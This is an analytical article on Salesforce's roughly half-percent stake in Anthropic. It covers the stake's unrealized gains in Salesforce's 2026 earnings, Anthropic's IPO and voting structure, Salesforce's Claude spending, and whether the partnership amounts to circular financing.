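Besides charging for access to its records, Salesforce owns part of Anthropic, buys Claude for its products and staff, and sells software to Anthropic. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s IPO filing means Salesforce’s early AI bet is about to become...* argues that Salesforce therefore benefits whichever company's products capture more of the value. That depends on the size of the stake, which is large compared with Salesforce's quarterly profits but is a tiny share of Anthropic.

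### A stake of about half a percent

Salesforce first invested roughly $50 million in Anthropic in 2023 and has joined every funding round since, according to The Next Web, which draws on Bloomberg. At the end of January 2026, Anthropic made up about 22% of Salesforce's $7.6 billion in strategic investments (its holdings in other companies), or about $1.7 billion. By July 31, the Anthropic stake had grown to about 45% of $11.3 billion, or about $5.1 billion.

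In between, Anthropic had raised money at a valuation of $965 billion, which would make Salesforce's stake about 0.5%. This is an estimate because Salesforce gives rounded percentages, and the value in its accounts may adjust for differences between its shares and those Anthropic sold most recently.

Two of The Next Web's figures from June are misleading. It said Anthropic made up two-thirds of Salesforce's investment portfolio, but it compared the stake's new value with a portfolio total from before the increase. It also said the original $50 million had grown roughly 100-fold, which ignores Salesforce's later investments. Zoom invested about $51 million in Anthropic in May 2023, and The Next Web values that holding at about $1.3 billion. If Salesforce's first investment grew about as much, it accounts for only about a quarter of the stake.

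Anthropic's shares had no market price until November 2026. American accounting rules let a company record such shares at cost and adjust their recorded value when the private company sells similar shares at a different price. Amazon, a much larger investor than Salesforce, raised the recorded value of its Anthropic shares by about $50.5 billion in the second quarter of 2026 "to reflect observable changes in price", according to the Amazon filing quoted in AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*.

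The funding rounds listed in Sacra's profile *Anthropic* show how Salesforce can record a gain on its Anthropic shares without selling them or receiving any cash. In February 2026 investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion. In May they put in $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, including the new money, so the existing shares were worth $900 billion. Shares that Salesforce held at $1 billion after the February round would have risen to nearly $2.4 billion, and Salesforce would have recorded the difference as a gain.

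### What the gains did to Salesforce's profit

Salesforce recorded $2.7 billion of unrealized gains on its investment in Anthropic in the quarter to July 31. Salesforce (2026) announced the results on August 26, the same day as Claudeforce, and Benioff called the quarter "one of our best quarters ever". The last column of the table excludes the investment gains, using the tax rates Salesforce gives for them.

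| | Quarter to July 2025 | Quarter to July 2026 | July 2026 without investment gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $10.2 billion | $11.3 billion | $11.3 billion |
| Operating income | $2.33 billion | $2.33 billion | $2.33 billion |
| Net gains on strategic investments | $6 million | $2.61 billion | none |
| Net income | $1.89 billion | $3.53 billion | about $1.53 billion |
| Earnings per share | $1.96 | $4.29 | $1.86 |
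| Adjusted earnings per share | about $2.91 | $5.90 | $3.37 |

Revenue rose 11%, but operating income, the profit from selling software before interest, investments and tax, did not grow. The direct cost of providing the software and services rose 18%, or about $400 million, partly because of spending on hosting and generative AI. Interest payments rose from $67 million to $473 million.

Without Anthropic, Salesforce would have had a fairly ordinary quarter. Its adjusted earnings, which leave out costs such as staff pay in shares but include investment gains, were $5.90 per share, and the gains supplied $2.53 of that. The remaining $3.37 was still 16% more than a year earlier, but Salesforce had been buying back shares and had about 15% fewer outstanding, so it was dividing much the same profit among fewer shares.

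In the next quarter, to October 31, revenue rose 13% to $11.6 billion, and the operating margin (operating income as a percentage of revenue) rose from 21.3% to 22.8%, according to Xinhua's *Salesforce reports record Q3 revenue despite falling net income* (2026). Operating income was therefore about $2.65 billion, up roughly a fifth. Net income, however, fell 2.5% to $2.03 billion. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported a $263 million gain on investments in the year-earlier quarter, which may partly explain the fall.

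Adjusted earnings were $4.14 per share, well above the $3.42 to $3.44 that Salesforce forecast in August, assuming no investment gains. Some of the difference may have come from investment gains, but the software business clearly did better than forecast too. Anthropic's last announced private round was in May, so there was no obvious reason for another large increase in the value of Salesforce's stake.

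Investors paid more attention to the outlook. Salesforce forecast revenue growth of 8% to 10% for the following quarter, and its shares fell more than 10% in after-hours trading, Wheatley (2026) reported in *Salesforce's stock nosedives as soft guidance undermines a stellar quarter*.

### What the listing changes

Anthropic priced its initial public offering (IPO) at $83 per share on November 18 (Anthropic, 2026). That valued the company at $1.5 trillion (Scripps News, *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share*, 2026). Shares opened at $111.50 the next day, which briefly raised its value to more than $2 trillion (Constantin, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*, 2026).

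If Salesforce still owned 0.5%, its shares were worth about $7.5 billion at the offer price and $10 billion at the first trade. The true figures may be lower because Anthropic has issued new shares since May, diluting earlier shareholders. Existing shareholders together sold less than $2 billion of stock in the offering, so Salesforce could have sold at most part of its stake there.

All this happened after Salesforce's October quarter had closed, so the effect should first appear in the results for the quarter ending January 31, 2027. After that, Salesforce will probably adjust the value of the holding in its accounts to the market price every quarter. On a $7.5 billion holding, a 10% move in Anthropic's shares would change Salesforce's pre-tax profit by $750 million, or about 70 cents per share after tax. Salesforce's forecast for the January quarter is $3.39 to $3.41 per share, which excludes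 investment gains if the company followed its August practice. Reported earnings could therefore be far from the forecast because of a change in Anthropic's share price, even if software sales are as expected.

The listing also determined how much say a shareholder like Salesforce has in Anthropic. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its filing to go public, describes a trust that has no financial interest in the company and generally elects a majority of the board. On most other matters, a company owned by the seven founders holds 50.1% of the votes. The holders of Anthropic's non-voting Class N shares are "primarily strategic business partners". These shares generally become voting shares when the partner sells them to an unrelated buyer.

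That description would fit Salesforce, although the prospectus's cover pages name no partners. Even with voting shares, half a percent of the stock would carry only about a quarter of a percent of the general vote, or a little more if many other shares have no vote. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders will largely run the company indefinitely. Salesforce can't use its shares to get lower prices or stop Anthropic from competing with it.

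Larger partners negotiated individual terms. Amazon agreed to cap its stake at 12%, and Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). Google's funding gives it leverage that Salesforce's much smaller investment is unlikely to provide.

### Payments in both directions

Benioff has said that Salesforce will spend $300 million on Anthropic tokens in 2026, according to The Next Web. Tokens are the small pieces of text that developers use to measure and charge for a model's work. The figure is a round, secondhand number for planned spending, so it indicates only the rough scale. It also doesn't separate Claude's use in Salesforce products from its use by Salesforce engineers for coding.

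At $300 million a year, Claude costs Salesforce well under 1% of its revenue of about $46 billion. That spending would also be a small part of Anthropic's revenue. Sacra reports that Anthropic's revenue was $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026 and that no customer accounted for more than 10% of it. Even if all the Claude spending were new and counted as a direct cost of Salesforce's products, the $75 million a quarter would make up less than a fifth of the increase in those costs in the July quarter.

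Anthropic also pays Salesforce for Slack and Agentforce Sales, though the companies gave no amount when they announced this. Office and sales software for one company probably costs far less than $300 million of model use, so Anthropic almost certainly receives more from Salesforce than it pays.

Salesforce also needs to earn back what it spends on models, and it has become harder for outsiders to judge whether it does. In August it reported that Agentforce's annual recurring revenue, the yearly value of current subscriptions, had passed $1.5 billion, up more than 240%. That rate somewhat overstates Agentforce's growth, because Salesforce had just started to count Slackbot and Headless 360 in the total. In December it stopped reporting the figure after four quarters, according to *Salesforce Stops Reporting AI Revenue After Four Quarters* (Faisal, 2026).

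In its place, Salesforce reported that its agents had completed 7.2 billion tasks in the quarter, up from a "recalibrated" 4 billion in the previous quarter. In August it had reported 3.2 billion for that earlier quarter, so it has also changed how it counts tasks. When Salesforce (2026) reorganised its revenue categories for the year, it explained that Agentforce was now embedded in every application, which does make separate revenue harder to define. The change doesn't mean that sales fell, but a count of tasks can't show whether customers pay more for Claude's work than it costs Salesforce.

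### Whether the spending comes back through the stake

Salesforce's purchases could in theory partly pay for themselves, because they add to Anthropic's revenue, which makes Salesforce's stake in Anthropic more valuable. Salesforce owns about 0.5% of the shares, so Anthropic's total value has to rise by about $190 for Salesforce to get back one dollar.

Investors value Anthropic's revenue far less highly than that. Sacra estimates that Anthropic's annualized revenue was $80 billion at the end of October. At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, investors were paying about $19 for each dollar of annual revenue, and at the brief peak of $2 trillion, about $25. Salesforce's share of that $19 is ten cents, so if it spends $300 million a year on Claude, its stake might be worth $30 million more as a result.

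Even this overstates the gain, because the valuation rises only once, when investors account for the new revenue, while Salesforce has to keep paying every year to maintain the increase. The average ratio may be too low, since one well-known customer could persuade investors that others will follow. But for Salesforce to recover its spending, investors would have to value the revenue it provides at ten times the average ratio.

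By the same calculation, owning Anthropic shares gave Salesforce only a weak financial motive for making Claude the default in Slack, though customers might reasonably suspect that the shares were the reason. If another developer's model did the same work for 10% less, switching would save Salesforce $30 million in the first year, as much as it would lose on its stake, and another $30 million every year after that.

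Constellation Research's *Salesforce delivers strong Q3 as Agentforce, Data 360 surge* quotes Salesforce's management from a December 2025 earnings call. They described language models as "commodities" that the company can "swap" in and out, and added, "The lowest cost one is the best one for us". This was partly a message to suppliers about prices. Salesforce has since given Claude several default roles, so it doesn't treat the models as entirely interchangeable.

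The stake also gives Salesforce little protection if Claude takes business away from it. Suppose customers moved $1 billion of annual spending from Salesforce to Anthropic. At the same ratio of value to revenue, Anthropic would gain $19 billion in value. Salesforce's share of that gain would be about $100 million, but it would lose $1 billion in revenue every year. The Next Web's idea that Salesforce wins either way would hold only if Salesforce had a far larger stake.

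Anthropic has already lost business by competing with a customer. Sacra cites a Forbes report that Spellbook, which sells contract-review software, moved much of its model spending to OpenAI after Anthropic entered the same market with Claude for Legal. Salesforce could do the same if Anthropic began selling customer records software.

### Early access, joint products and introductions

The companies may help each other in ways that don't depend on the share price. The best evidence is for joint product development, since Salesforce in Claude grew out of Anthropic's experience as a customer. Salesforce didn't need to own shares for this, although several years of dealings between the companies probably made it easier.

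Salesforce also gains if Claude sends more work to its platform. In August, Benioff told investors that agents' calls to Salesforce's applications through MCP and typed commands had increased sixfold (Millward, 2026, *Salesforce CEO Benioff Says ‘Apps Are Not Dying’*). That figure covers all agents, so Claude's share of the increase is unknown. Salesforce will profit only if it can charge enough for the calls.

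Early access has brought smaller gains. Other models soon joined Claude inside the trust boundary, and any Bedrock customer can buy the same Claude models. Anthropic's sales plugin had a head start of about eleven weeks. On December 2, Salesforce launched ChatGPTforce, which lets salespeople prepare for meetings and update their deals from ChatGPT, and Wheatley notes that Microsoft's Copilot has a similar connection. It makes sense for Salesforce to be available in every assistant its customers use, whether or not it owns shares in the developer.

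Salesforce's contacts with large companies probably helped Anthropic most in the early years. Salesforce Ventures, Salesforce's investment arm, writes in *Anthropic’s $13B Series F* that its events and introductions led to new customers for Anthropic, including Accenture, Barclays and Coinbase. The firm has an interest in advertising its usefulness to start-ups, and such large companies might well have found Claude anyway. By September 2026, more than 11,900 customers had each spent at least $100,000 with Anthropic over the previous year, so a few introductions matter much less now.

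Salesforce's name may also have reassured other investors in 2023, when Anthropic had little revenue. It is very unlikely to have been decisive in the $65 billion round in May 2026, which four investment firms led. Salesforce's shareholders seem unimpressed by the stake. According to Faisal, the company's share price was down about 27% for the year, despite billions in gains on Anthropic.

### The circularity argument

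Critics of AI finance worry about money that circulates between investors and the companies they fund. A cloud company invests in an AI developer, which spends the money on the investor's computing services, and the investor reports that spending as revenue. The developer uses the computing capacity to grow and raises more money at a higher valuation, so the investor also reports a gain on its shares. Both companies look more successful, although some of the money has only moved between them.

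The concern applies most directly to Amazon and Google. Before the listing, PitchBook (2026) warned that they are Anthropic's largest shareholders and also its largest "revenue counterparties". If either withdrew, Anthropic would lose both sales and a source of capital.

One reply is that these partners resell Claude, so much of the money comes from other companies that want to use it. Salesforce, for example, runs Claude in its products through Amazon. Sacra's figures partly support this view. Customers outside the top five supplied 79% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, and Anthropic's operations brought in $6.6 billion in cash over nine months. These figures make it unlikely that demand exists only between investors and the companies they fund, although the five largest customers still supplied about a quarter of the nine-month revenue.

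The argument is weaker still for Salesforce. It gets computing work in return for its $300 million, and Anthropic spends too little on Slack and sales software to make much difference to Salesforce's revenue. Salesforce bought shares in the same rounds that raised the value of its earlier ones, which could make the gains on its stake look more suspect, but other investors led those rounds and stock market buyers then paid considerably more.

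The partnership still carries a risk of correlated losses. If companies decided that AI agents weren't worth the cost, Salesforce would sell less Agentforce, Anthropic would sell less Claude, and Anthropic's shares would probably fall. Salesforce would then have to report the loss on its stake in the same quarters as its own disappointing AI sales.
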